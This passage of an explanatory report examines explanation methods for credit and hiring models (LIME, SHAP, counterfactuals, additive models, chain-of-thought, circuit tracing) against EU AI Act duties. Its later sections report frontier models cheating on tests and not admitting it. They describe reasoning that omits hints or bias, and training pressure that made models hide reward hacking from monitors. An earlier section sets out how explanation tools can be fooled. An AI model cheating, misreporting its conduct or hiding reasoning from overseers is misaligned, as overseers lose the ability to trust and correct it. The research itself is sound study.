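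Most of this information is not written for the patient. If the tumour program misses her cancer, the device rules do not entitle her to an explanation of its output. She can ask for her medical records, and in a public hospital she may also be able to use state freedom of information law, but neither route requires anyone to create an explanation the software never produced.

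## How explanation methods work on prediction models, and where they mislead

Anyone who has to give reasons for a model's output can look for them after the model is trained, using a post-hoc method such as feature attribution or a counterfactual explanation. The alternative is to build a model that people can read without such a method.

A smaller version of the kitchen loan shows how these approaches differ. Suppose the bank's model uses only income and savings, each either low or average, and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 62:

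| Income | Savings | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 70 | Approved |
| Low | Average | 60 | Refused |
| Average | Low | 65 | Approved |
| Low | Low | 40 | Refused |

Our applicant has low income and low savings, so she scores 40. Low income alone lowers the score by 10 points and low savings alone lowers it by 5, but together they lower it by 30. The extra 15 points come from an interaction, meaning the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Most of the difficulty in explaining this refusal comes from those 15 points, because neither input alone accounts for them.

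### Feature attribution

#### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any type of model, since the user only has to submit cases and read the results. It has four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the case.
2. Run the complex model on each copy.
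3. Give each copy a weight, with higher weights for copies closer to the original.
4. Fit a simple model to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs.

The simple model *g* is the one that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the complex model, *z* is an altered copy, π(*z*) is its weight and Ω(*g*) is a penalty that keeps *g* short. The numbers that *g* attaches to the inputs are the explanation.

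The loan example has only four possible cases. If each changed input halves a copy's weight, the best fit gives −20 for low income and −15 for low savings. If each change cuts the weight by three quarters instead, the numbers become −22 and −17. The applicant and the bank's model are the same in both calculations, and only the definition of "close" has changed.

The simple model also fits imperfectly. With the halved weights, it gives the applicant 41.7 points instead of 40. It predicts that she would score 61.7 with an average income, just below the cut-off, whereas the bank's model would give her 65 and approve the loan. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind. They suggested measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the result to the user, who otherwise cannot know about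 the error.

LIME can still be very useful to developers, because even an inexact explanation can expose a flaw that an accuracy figure hides. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a program that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. The explanations showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. In the training data, 99 per cent of the posts containing "Posting" were about atheism.

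#### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is based on the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to a model's inputs. The calculation starts from a baseline case and changes its inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score moves at each step. The order matters when inputs interact, so SHAP averages each input's effect over all possible orders.

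Take the average applicant, who scores 70, as the baseline. If income changes first, the score falls by 10 to 60, and the change in savings then takes it down by 20 to 40. If savings change first, the score falls by 5 to 65, and income then takes it down by 25. On average, income contributes −17.5 and savings −12.5, which add up to the full 30 points. The general formula for an input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

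Here *F* is the set of all inputs, and *S* is any subset of *F* that excludes *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the score when the inputs in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which all the inputs in *S*, and only those, come before *i*. With two inputs, the fraction is always one half.

Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP is the only additive attribution method with three properties: the contributions add up exactly to the model's output, a missing input contributes nothing, and an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input matters more. This is a good argument for the formula, but it depends on a prior choice about how to handle "missing" inputs. A credit model needs a value for savings even when the calculation is meant to leave savings out, so somebody has to choose one.

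That choice can change the explanation completely. Suppose the bank compares our applicant with someone who also has a low income but has average savings, and so scores 60. Changing the income has no effect, because both incomes are low. Changing the savings takes the score from 60 to 40. SHAP now attributes 0 to income and −20 to savings.

The usual software fills in missing inputs with values from many real applicants and averages the resulting scores. This avoids relying on one baseline person, but the results still depend on who is in the comparison group. Exact calculation also becomes slow because each extra input doubles the number of groups *S*. Twenty inputs give more than a million groups, so many implementations use shortcuts or estimates.

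### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual method looks for the smallest change to a case that would flip the decision. In our example, giving the applicant an average income would raise her score to 65, enough for approval, while giving her average savings would raise it only to 60. The explanation is therefore that she would have got the loan with an average income.

With realistic inputs, someone has to define the "smallest" change. They must decide whether $5,000 more in income is a bigger change than $5,000 more in savings, and whether the search may change things an applicant cannot, such as her age. Different choices can produce different counterfactuals, all of them true. There are also too many combinations to try them all, so most tools find a nearby case without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

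People naturally read more into a counterfactual explanation than it contains. In an example from *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that she would need $14,000. She plans to save the difference over two years, assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns more. The counterfactual covers only a hypothetical applicant who is still 32 and has exactly $14,000, so with a complex model either assumption could be false.

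### Three correct answers to one refusal

For the applicant who scored 40, the methods have now produced three exact answers:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Why did she score 30 points less than the average applicant? | Income −17.5, savings −12.5 |
| Why did she score 20 points less than someone with the same low income but average savings? | Income 0, savings −20 |
| Which single change would have won approval? | Average income, but not average savings |

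All three answers are correct, but the bank could harm her by sending one without the question it answers. If she learned only that savings accounted for −20 and income for nothing, she would sensibly start saving. Once she had average savings, she would reapply, score 60 and get another refusal.

The confusion arises partly because SHAP explains the score here, not the decision the applicant cares about. In all four cases, the decision depends only on income. Savings change the score by up to 20 points but never move it across the cut-off.

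### Models that people can read

Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A short rule list is one such model. A computer or a person checks its conditions in order and stops at the first that applies. The list "if income is low, refuse; otherwise approve" reproduces every decision in our example, and the applicant can see which rule decided her case. But the list loses information because it treats scores of 60 and 40 alike. Longer lists can make finer distinctions, but each new rule makes them harder to read.

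Additive models keep the score. They give each input its own curve and add up the results:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_m(x_m)$$

Here β₀ is a starting value and each *f* is the curve for one input. For outcomes such as default or no default, a fixed formula usually then converts the sum into a probability. A loan officer can explain the applicant's result by reading the value for her income off one curve and the value for her savings off another. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used additive model, learns these curves from many small decision trees.

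An additive model cannot represent an interaction. If it subtracted 10 points for low income and 5 for low savings, it would give our applicant 55 instead of 40. Developers can add terms for selected pairs of inputs, such as an extra −15 when both are low. But *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) points out that a prediction then no longer splits into one contribution per input, because the pair term belongs to both inputs.

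That paper proposes a compromise called CALM, which gives an input several curves and a simple condition for choosing between them. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, 8 am adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. In a small user study, people answered 54 per cent of questions correctly using these curves and 34 per cent using an ordinary pairwise model.

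In our loan example, CALM could use one savings curve for people with low incomes and another for everyone else. The applicant would then lose 10 points for income and 20 for savings. A model that split the income curve instead would produce the same four scores but deduct 25 points for income and 5 for savings. Even when people can read how a model calculates a score, the developer's choices or the training procedure can determine which input appears most responsible for a low score.

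Some additive models are also hard to read. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that methods such as EBM often learn curves and pair terms too irregular for practitioners to check against their knowledge of the subject. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a single smooth peak or valley. This makes the model somewhat less flexible, but lets an expert judge whether each shape is sensible.

### Unstable, conflicting and manipulated explanations

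#### Instability

An explanation is stable if near-identical cases, or repeated runs on one case, give similar results. LIME normally draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant may give different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Drawing more copies reduces this problem, but it does not determine how close the copies should be to the original case.

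SHAP gives the same answer every time when calculated exactly, but similar people can still get very different explanations. In a heart disease model from the explanation cards paper, a patient's 50 most similar fellow patients had both positive and negative SHAP values for age, even when they were almost the same age. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores LIME 1 out of 5 for stability and SHAP 4, but these scores are expert ratings, not measurements.

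An explanation can be unstable and still be correct. SHAP values add up to the model's output, so if the output jumps between two similar people, at least one SHAP value has to jump too. Smoothing out that jump would make the explanation less faithful to the model. The organisation using the model should then worry about the model, since it treats similar people differently.

Readable models can also be unstable, because retraining may change their structure. In the CALM paper, five versions of the model were fitted to overlapping parts of each dataset, and all five had the same structure for 71 per cent of the inputs. An applicant could therefore get an accurate explanation in March and a different one in June after a routine update.

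#### Disagreement

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies which found that different explanation methods tend to give widely different results. The loan example suggests two reasons. The methods may measure different things, as SHAP does with two different baselines, or one may be a poor approximation, as LIME was when it predicted 61.7 instead of 65. Someone who receives two conflicting lists of numbers cannot tell which reason applies.

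There is also no true attribution to check attributions against, because the 15 points from the interaction can't be traced to a single input. SHAP splits them equally, which is a reasonable convention, but nothing in the model makes that split the correct one. Counterfactuals are easier to check because anyone with access to the bank's model can enter an average income and see whether the score reaches 62.

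If the bank did not want to discuss how it treats people on low incomes, it could pick the baseline that gives income a contribution of 0. Every number would still be correct.

#### Manipulation

A company can also deliberately fool LIME and SHAP, as Slack and colleagues showed in 2020. Both methods run the model on artificial cases, such as a person with our applicant's income and somebody else's savings. A company can train a detector to recognise such cases. Its system then applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants and a harmless one to the artificial cases, so the explanation describes the harmless rule.

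Later work found more weaknesses. In 2021, Slack and colleagues showed that an adversary can train a model whose counterfactual explanations are unstable. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues described how to build a model whose explanations always look harmless. In 2025, Hwang and colleagues found that SHAP's results depend on how developers represent the inputs, so even recording age in bands instead of years could make age look less important.

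Outsiders may struggle to detect misleading explanations. A 2024 study by Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, cited by Günther and colleagues, found that local explanations are hard to audit after the fact. An authority with access to the model can do better by ignoring the explanations and testing the model directly on real cases. If applicants who differ only in ethnic origin get different scores, the scores depend on ethnic origin, even if the explanations list only harmless factors.

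### How much one explanation shows about a complex model

Suppose the bank is honest and calculates its explanation perfectly. Günther and colleagues investigated whether people could then learn anything from the explanation about how the model treats other cases. People use explanations to draw such conclusions, for example about what would happen if they reapplied with more savings.

Suppose the applicant knows her score and the general type of model. Many models fit those facts, and the explanation rules out the ones that would have explained her score differently. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if there is some chance that, on a random sample of other cases, the remaining models can no longer produce every pattern of outputs that was possible before. If they always can, for samples of any size, the explanation is uninformative.

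They proved that common methods are uninformative for complex models and become informative for simple enough ones:

- **SHAP** is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, but informative if the depth has a known limit.
- **Gradient explanations**, which report how steeply the output changes at the applicant's position and are closely related to LIME, are uninformative unless there is a limit on how abruptly that slope can change.
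- **Counterfactuals** are informative if they are guaranteed to be the nearest case with a different decision, because everyone closer to the applicant must then get the same decision as her. Without that guarantee, which practical tools lack, they are uninformative for complex models.

An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with her, such as the same income to the cent. A deep enough tree can isolate a tiny region around anyone who shares none of her values and give that person any score without affecting her SHAP values. This remains possible after collecting any finite number of explanations.

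#### What the result assumes

The proofs cover data in tables, not text or images. For SHAP on trees, they also assume that any combination of input values can occur. Real inputs are often linked, as when people with high incomes also have high savings, but such links may make SHAP even less informative. Günther and colleagues give an example with two perfectly linked inputs in which SHAP is uninformative even for a simple model, because its values depend partly on combinations that never occur.

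The most important assumption is that the recipient of an explanation wants certainty. A developer who sees similar SHAP values for a thousand similar applicants can reasonably expect similar values for the next one, even though she could be wrong if the model is unusual enough. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work. They also accept that explanations can be useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional false lead does little damage.

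The numbers in our loan example, −17.5 and −12.5, are still exactly right for the baseline used. The theorem concerns what someone can safely infer from them about other cases.

Real credit models have some limit on their complexity, so the negative result does not strictly apply to them, but the positive result has little practical use. A model that adds up 300 trees, each six questions deep, is equivalent to a single tree up to 1,800 questions deep. SHAP counts as informative for such a tree, but the proof requires a sample of about 2 to the power of 1,800 people, far more than have ever lived. "Informative" is also a weak standard, because ruling out even a tiny range of behaviour is enough to meet it.

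A bank can improve an explanation by stating which cases it covers, which is the idea behind explanation cards. For example, it could check that the advice to raise income holds for every savings balance below $10,000. The applicant would then know that the advice applies across that whole range, however complex the model is elsewhere.

### When a SHAP plot misreads an interaction

Analysts often plot the SHAP values of many people at once, with one input on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. When inputs interact, the plot can mislead readers about how the output would change if that input changed.

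In the loan example, an average income would raise our applicant's score by 25 points to 65, and she would get the loan. With the average applicant as the baseline, the income plot shows −17.5 for her and 0 for people with average incomes, so the gain appears to be only 17.5 points. That would bring her to 57.5, which would still mean a refusal. The other 7.5 points are in the savings plot, because the contribution of her low savings shrinks from −12.5 to −5 when her income rises.

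A plot can even suggest the wrong direction for an input's effect. For one patient in the heart disease model, SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients, which suggested that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. But when the researchers increased only the patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The SHAP values of other inputs, such as chest pain during exercise, may also have changed with age, which the age plot could not show.

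One warning sign is vertical spread, where people with the same value of an input have different SHAP values. Koike found a lot of it in a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and notes that the plots do not show which other inputs cause it. To rule out interactions, the plots for all the inputs would have to be free of spread, because a single plot can look fairly tidy and still mislead, as the one for age did.

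Additive models don't have this problem because no input's contribution depends on another input. Each SHAP value is the height of that input's curve minus the curve's average. If low income always lowered the score by 10 points, raising it to average would add 10 points regardless of the applicant's savings, and the plot would show this correctly.

However, they still have the informativeness problem. Günther and colleagues proved that SHAP is uninformative even for additive models if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, because one point on a curve does not show what happens next to it. The simple remedy is to publish the whole curve.

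### Do readable models lose accuracy?

A bank might accept these criticisms of post-hoc explanations and still prefer a complex model because it predicts defaults better. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) called it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and argued that they usually don't when the data has meaningful inputs. Recent comparisons on such data partly support her. Interpretable models are often only slightly less accurate, but the gap is larger for some tasks and may be growing as complex models improve.

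The CALM study compared XGBoost, a popular program that builds models out of many small decision trees, with additive models that had no pair terms. It used 24 datasets and did not tune either method to individual datasets. XGBoost was clearly more accurate on 12 of the 14 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, but on only 5 of the 10 where the task was to sort cases into two classes, such as default and repayment. Where there was a gap, the CALM method closed about a third of it.

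Much of the loss comes from leaving out interactions between features. Koike compared EBM with and without pair terms on six datasets. Adding pair terms halved the error in predicting bicycle rentals, from 99.8 to 49.4, probably because the hour's effect depends on whether people are working. Pair terms made almost no difference on the three classification tasks. The biggest improvement in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, was from 0.857 to 0.865.

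A larger benchmark is less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 types of model on 51 carefully chosen datasets. It rated them with chess-style Elo scores, in which a 400-point lead means winning about 10 times out of 11. When several versions of each model were tuned and combined, EBM scored 1,292, XGBoost 1,446 and LightGBM, a program similar to XGBoost, 1,532. XGBoost should therefore beat EBM about 71 per cent of the time, and LightGBM should beat it about 80 per cent of the time. EBM normally includes pair terms, so a purely additive version might do worse.

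Elo scores show how often one model beats another but not by how much. TabArena measures this with "improvability", which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than a given model's. Average improvability was 14.4 per cent for EBM, 9.1 per cent for XGBoost and 8.3 per cent for LightGBM. Very roughly, EBM's error was 6 per cent higher than XGBoost's. An increase of that size would lower a credit model's AUC from 0.80 to about 0.79. A large lender might lose a significant amount of money from that difference, but few applicants would notice it.

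The most accurate models have since moved further ahead. They are now foundation models for tables, neural networks trained in advance on many datasets that can make predictions for a new one without further tuning. In a November 2026 comparison of 99 methods on the 51 TabArena datasets, reported in *TabAbax* (2026), the leading model, Kumo-Tabular, won 95 per cent of its comparisons and had an improvability of 4.4 per cent. The Elo scores are not comparable with those from 2025 because the methods compared have changed. But a bank that insists on a readable model is probably giving up more accuracy, relative to the best available, than a year ago.

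To find out how much accuracy a particular bank would lose by using a readable model, its supplier can train one on the same loan records and compare it with the existing model on applicants whose records weren't used to train either. A benchmark average can't show this. If most of the gap comes from a few interactions between inputs, the supplier may be able to add them and keep the model readable. In our example, adding the line "low income and low savings together: −15" would make the readable model reproduce the bank's scores exactly, and a loan officer could explain that line to the applicant.

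## Whether language models can explain their own outputs

The bank's credit model has a short list of inputs, so a method such as SHAP can estimate how much each one contributed to a decision. Suppose the bank is also hiring a branch manager, and its screening software uses a large language model to compare each CV with the job description and recommend whether to interview the candidate. A public authority could use similar software to assess claims for benefits. Both uses can be high-risk under Annex III.

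A language model splits text into tokens, short pieces that are often whole words. A two-page CV has perhaps a thousand. Attribution methods can estimate how much each token affected the output, but a candidate would learn little from a list in which "managed" raises her chances slightly and "2019" lowers them. Words also interact far more than the inputs of a credit model do.

Unlike the credit model, the language model can also reply when a recruiter asks why it made a recommendation. It will give a clear, polite explanation, perhaps that the candidate lacks experience with budgets. But it generates that explanation as it generates any other text, one likely token after another, and nothing in this process guarantees that the explanation matches what led to the recommendation. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security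 Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Hiring is a different task, but a model's account of its own conduct is not reliable enough to accept without a check.

### Building on somebody else's model

Few companies train their own large language models. In our example, an AI lab makes a general-purpose model, a software company builds the screening product on it, and the bank uses the product. The software company is the provider of the high-risk system, so it must meet Article 13, although the lab knows far more about the model. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* notes that the provider of the system and the provider of the model can be different companies, each with its own duties.

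#### What the lab must hand over

Under Article 53(1)(b), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, the lab must give documentation to companies that intend to build on its model. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with the Act. This duty has applied since August 2025, more than two years before the high-risk duties start. The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets the minimum contents:

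- the tasks and kinds of system the model is meant for, and the lab's acceptable use policies
- the release date, distribution methods, licence and relevant software versions
- the architecture and number of parameters
- how the model interacts with other hardware and software, and what a company needs to integrate it
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- where applicable, the type and origin of the training and test data, and how the lab curated them

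These items include neither a way to explain an output nor an accuracy figure. The software company could receive every item and still be unable to tell the bank how the model judges CVs.

Annex XII is only a minimum, though, and the software company has to comply with Article 13. The company could therefore argue that the lab must also share what it knows about, for example, how well the model's written reasoning matches its answers. The lab could reply that Article 53 protects its trade secrets or, more convincingly, that it can't hand over an explanation method that nobody has.

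Labs that publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this duty, unless the model poses systemic risk. A company that builds on an exempt model may get less documentation, but it can examine the model itself.

#### Help under a contract

Article 25(4), in the amended text of the European Commission's *Article 25*, requires the software company and the lab to make a written agreement specifying the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the software company needs to comply fully, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for hiring software.

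The agreement could do more for explanation than Annex XII because the two companies can fit it to the product. For example, it could require the lab to give the software company the model's full written reasoning instead of a summary, and to warn the company before replacing a version of the model. But a lab with thousands of customers will probably offer standard terms. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) also points out that supply chains are often far more complex than the roles in the Act. A screening product might use models from several labs.

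The bank would be in a worse position if, instead of buying a screening product, it gave the CVs to a general chatbot with instructions the bank had written. It would then be the provider, and might have no right to help from the chatbot's supplier. The bank could therefore have all of a provider's duties but very little of the information it needs to meet them.

#### Is this enough for Article 13?

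If Article 13 requires only that the bank can tell what an output means and how far to trust it, the software company can do much of the compliance work without the lab's help. It can run its product on old applications, measure how often repeated runs disagree, and identify which kinds of CV the product handles badly. It would still lack a clear benchmark for the right hiring decision.

If the bank needs reasons for individual recommendations, the software company would have to get them from the reasoning the model writes or from the model's internals, because the lab's documentation will not contain them.

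### Written reasoning

Many current models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are a more promising source of reasons than an explanation requested afterwards, because the model uses them as input when generating its answer, so they can affect it. However, they may still omit the factors that determined the answer.

#### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't know what decided a model's answer, so they plant an influence they can recognise. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes the test:

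1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is how often a model's reasoning mentions the hint when the hint has made it switch its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Young, the rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long, careful-looking explanation is not evidence of faithfulness.

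Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Across 10,276 switches, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time, with rates from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size barely predicted this rate.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's version, nearly twice its earlier rate, possibly because his hints were more explicit. Judging the same 10,276 cases by a second method raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent. The bank would therefore learn very little from a software company that quoted one such figure in its instructions for use.

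The acknowledgement rate also varied with the kind of hint, at 79.4 per cent for hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key but only 35.5 per cent for those presented as the model's own earlier choice. A recruiter's note that the bank had already rejected this candidate might similarly affect a model's output without being acknowledged.

Young also searched for keywords and found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. If the screening product shows recruiters only the final answer, they may never see the reasoning text, which is the most informative part.

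#### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a model's computation must leave things out. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, so the reasoning had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

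They also had three small models answer the same question many times. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90 per cent chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50 per cent. When hints were hidden in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

The distinction matters to researchers, but it would not help our candidate much, because she can't challenge a deciding factor that is missing from her explanation, even if the rest is accurate. Finding the factor in one attempt in 16 would not help her either, because the bank would send her only one explanation and would not know which attempt to choose.

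#### Loans and job applications

Similar omissions occur in the kinds of decision the Act regulates, not only in artificial tests such as exam questions with planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. A language model suggested factors that might matter, and software produced two versions of each application that differed in one factor. The researchers flagged a factor if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model mentioned it in its reasoning in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision changed.

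In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the decisions that changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, a sentence about religion changed the outcome. The model's reasoning treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

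A refused applicant who read the first version would have no reason to doubt it, since her debts were real and debt is a normal reason to refuse a loan. Only the comparison showed that religion had changed the decision.

These biases were small, so most applicants would have got the same decision either way. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, but the method does not depend on the model. The software company could use it on a single CV by changing one fact and running the product again, several times if the results vary. The company would then learn whether that fact affected the result without having to trust anything the model wrote.

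#### Penalising what the model writes

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), suggests that it could be a mistake for the software company to train its model never to mention age or ethnic origin in its reasoning. The quoted passage concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that applied training pressure to the model's written reasoning as well as its results.

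During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts left undisclosed in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the signs are a good measure of actual shortcuts, the number of undisclosed shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

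One small experiment on shortcuts can't show what would happen with a hiring model. But penalising the word "age" in the model's reasoning could train it to omit the word while still using age in its decisions, so the company's explanations would look cleaner and its discrimination might be unchanged. The company should penalise biased decisions instead of the reasoning. It can measure that bias with pairs of applications that differ only in age.

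#### Answers without written working

Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't solve the task without it, but models can increasingly solve tasks without writing out their reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. Earlier models in the tests could only solve problems that would take up to about six minutes.

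A recruiter often needs only a few minutes to decide whether to interview somebody. A model that can do mathematics that would take a person minutes, without writing out the steps, may not need written steps to make the same decision, although the two tasks aren't directly comparable. Any reasoning it does write could then be an accurate account of how it decided, a partial one, or an argument for a conclusion it had already reached, and the text would look much the same in each case.

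In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations still defend reading a model's reasoning as a safety measure, while accepting that it misses some misbehaviour. That is reasonable for a monitor, which is worth having if it catches many problems. But an explanation under Article 86 is about one decision, and the candidate can't tell whether the model's reasoning left out the real reason for hers.

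### Inspecting the model's internals

Researchers can also examine the model's computation instead of what it writes. As the model processes a CV, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Many concepts correspond to directions, which are patterns in these numbers that grow stronger when the concept is present.

#### Testing for one concept

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on hiring decisions. When they gave the models realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent between groups. The differences favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, even though the instructions warned against bias. The models' written reasoning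 contained neutral-sounding justifications that hid the difference.

In the models whose internals they could access, the researchers then averaged the activations for texts about each of two groups and subtracted one average from the other to find a direction for race or gender. When a model read a new CV, they moved its activations along that direction to the midpoint between the groups. This usually reduced the differences in interview rates to below 1 per cent, and always to below 2.5 per cent.

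The same technique could be used to test one candidate's rejection. If neutralising the race direction turned her rejection into an interview, the rejection depended on information along that direction. This would be much better evidence than the model's own account, but it would cover only the factor somebody chose to test. The direction might also carry information other than race. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge, for example, that a college's name can signal prestige and region as well as race.

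#### Tracing a whole answer

In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for studying how a model arrives at an answer. Researchers train a more readable substitute for parts of the model, made of units called features that tend to have recognisable meanings. For a single prompt, they draw a graph of which features activated which others to produce the answer. They check the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

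In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their graph of the model's computation showed an intermediate step for Texas before the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. The graph showed one route that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the one. The answer, 95, was right, but the explanation, though plausible, did not match the graph.

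Written reasoning needs this kind of check, but it is far from routine. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analysing even a few dozen words could take a person hours. A CV and a job description together might run to a thousand words or more, and a large employer may receive hundreds of applications for one job.

Researchers turned to substitutes partly because they believed a model's individual neurons mixed unrelated concepts. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If that holds across models, researchers could trace more of the computation through the model's own parts and worry less about errors in the substitute. But AISI warned in May 2026 that people may not be able to interpret the internals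 of future models.

#### From a graph to an answer

Even if the graphs were perfect, making one would require access to the model's weights and activations. A company that uses a lab's model over the internet normally sees neither. The "technical access" in Article 25(4) could in principle include both, or require the lab to run the analysis itself. But the agreement under Article 25(4) only has to reflect the generally acknowledged state of the art, and a method that fails on most short prompts would hardly qualify. A company using an open model has this access, but would need specialists to use it.

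Somebody would also have to explain the graph in a letter to the candidate. She wants to know whether, for example, a gap in her employment counted against her or the software overlooked the budget she managed as a volunteer. A graph might contain hundreds of features, each with a label that a researcher or another model chose after looking at examples. Whoever picked three or four features for the letter could leave out the one that mattered, just as the model's own reasoning can.

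The software company can avoid much of this difficulty by using the language model for only part of the task. Young describes a method in which a model translates a question into computer code and running the code produces the answer, so the written steps are the ones that determine it. In a screening product, the language model could extract facts such as qualifications and years of management experience, and a simple scorecard could use them to produce the recommendation. The candidate could then see how many points she got for each fact and correct any that the model had misread. The scorecard would miss strengths that don't fit its categories, so a bank that bought a language model to find those strengths would lose part of what it paid for.

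## Matching explanation methods to legal duties

A supplier may have to write a technical file, brief loan officers and help a bank answer refused applicants, and one explanation method may not suit all three tasks. To work out which methods suit which duties, Sovrano and colleagues turned Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86 of the AI Act into lists of properties that an explanation should have, then rated ten common methods against the lists.

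A legal expert on the team sorted the duties by who receives the explanation, what it covers and when they need it. This produced the following requirements:

| Property of the explanation | Article 11 (technical file) | Articles 13–14 (the bank and its officers) | Article 86 (the applicant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only factors that mattered | Required | Preferable | Required |
| Leaves out no factor that mattered | Required | Required | Required |
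| Covers the model's full reasoning | Required | Required within reason | Not required |
| Is stable | Required | Required | Required |
| Is hard to manipulate | Required | Required | Partly required |
| Is short | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Is detailed | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Scope | Global | Global and local | Local |
| Timing | Before any decision | Before and after | After the decision |

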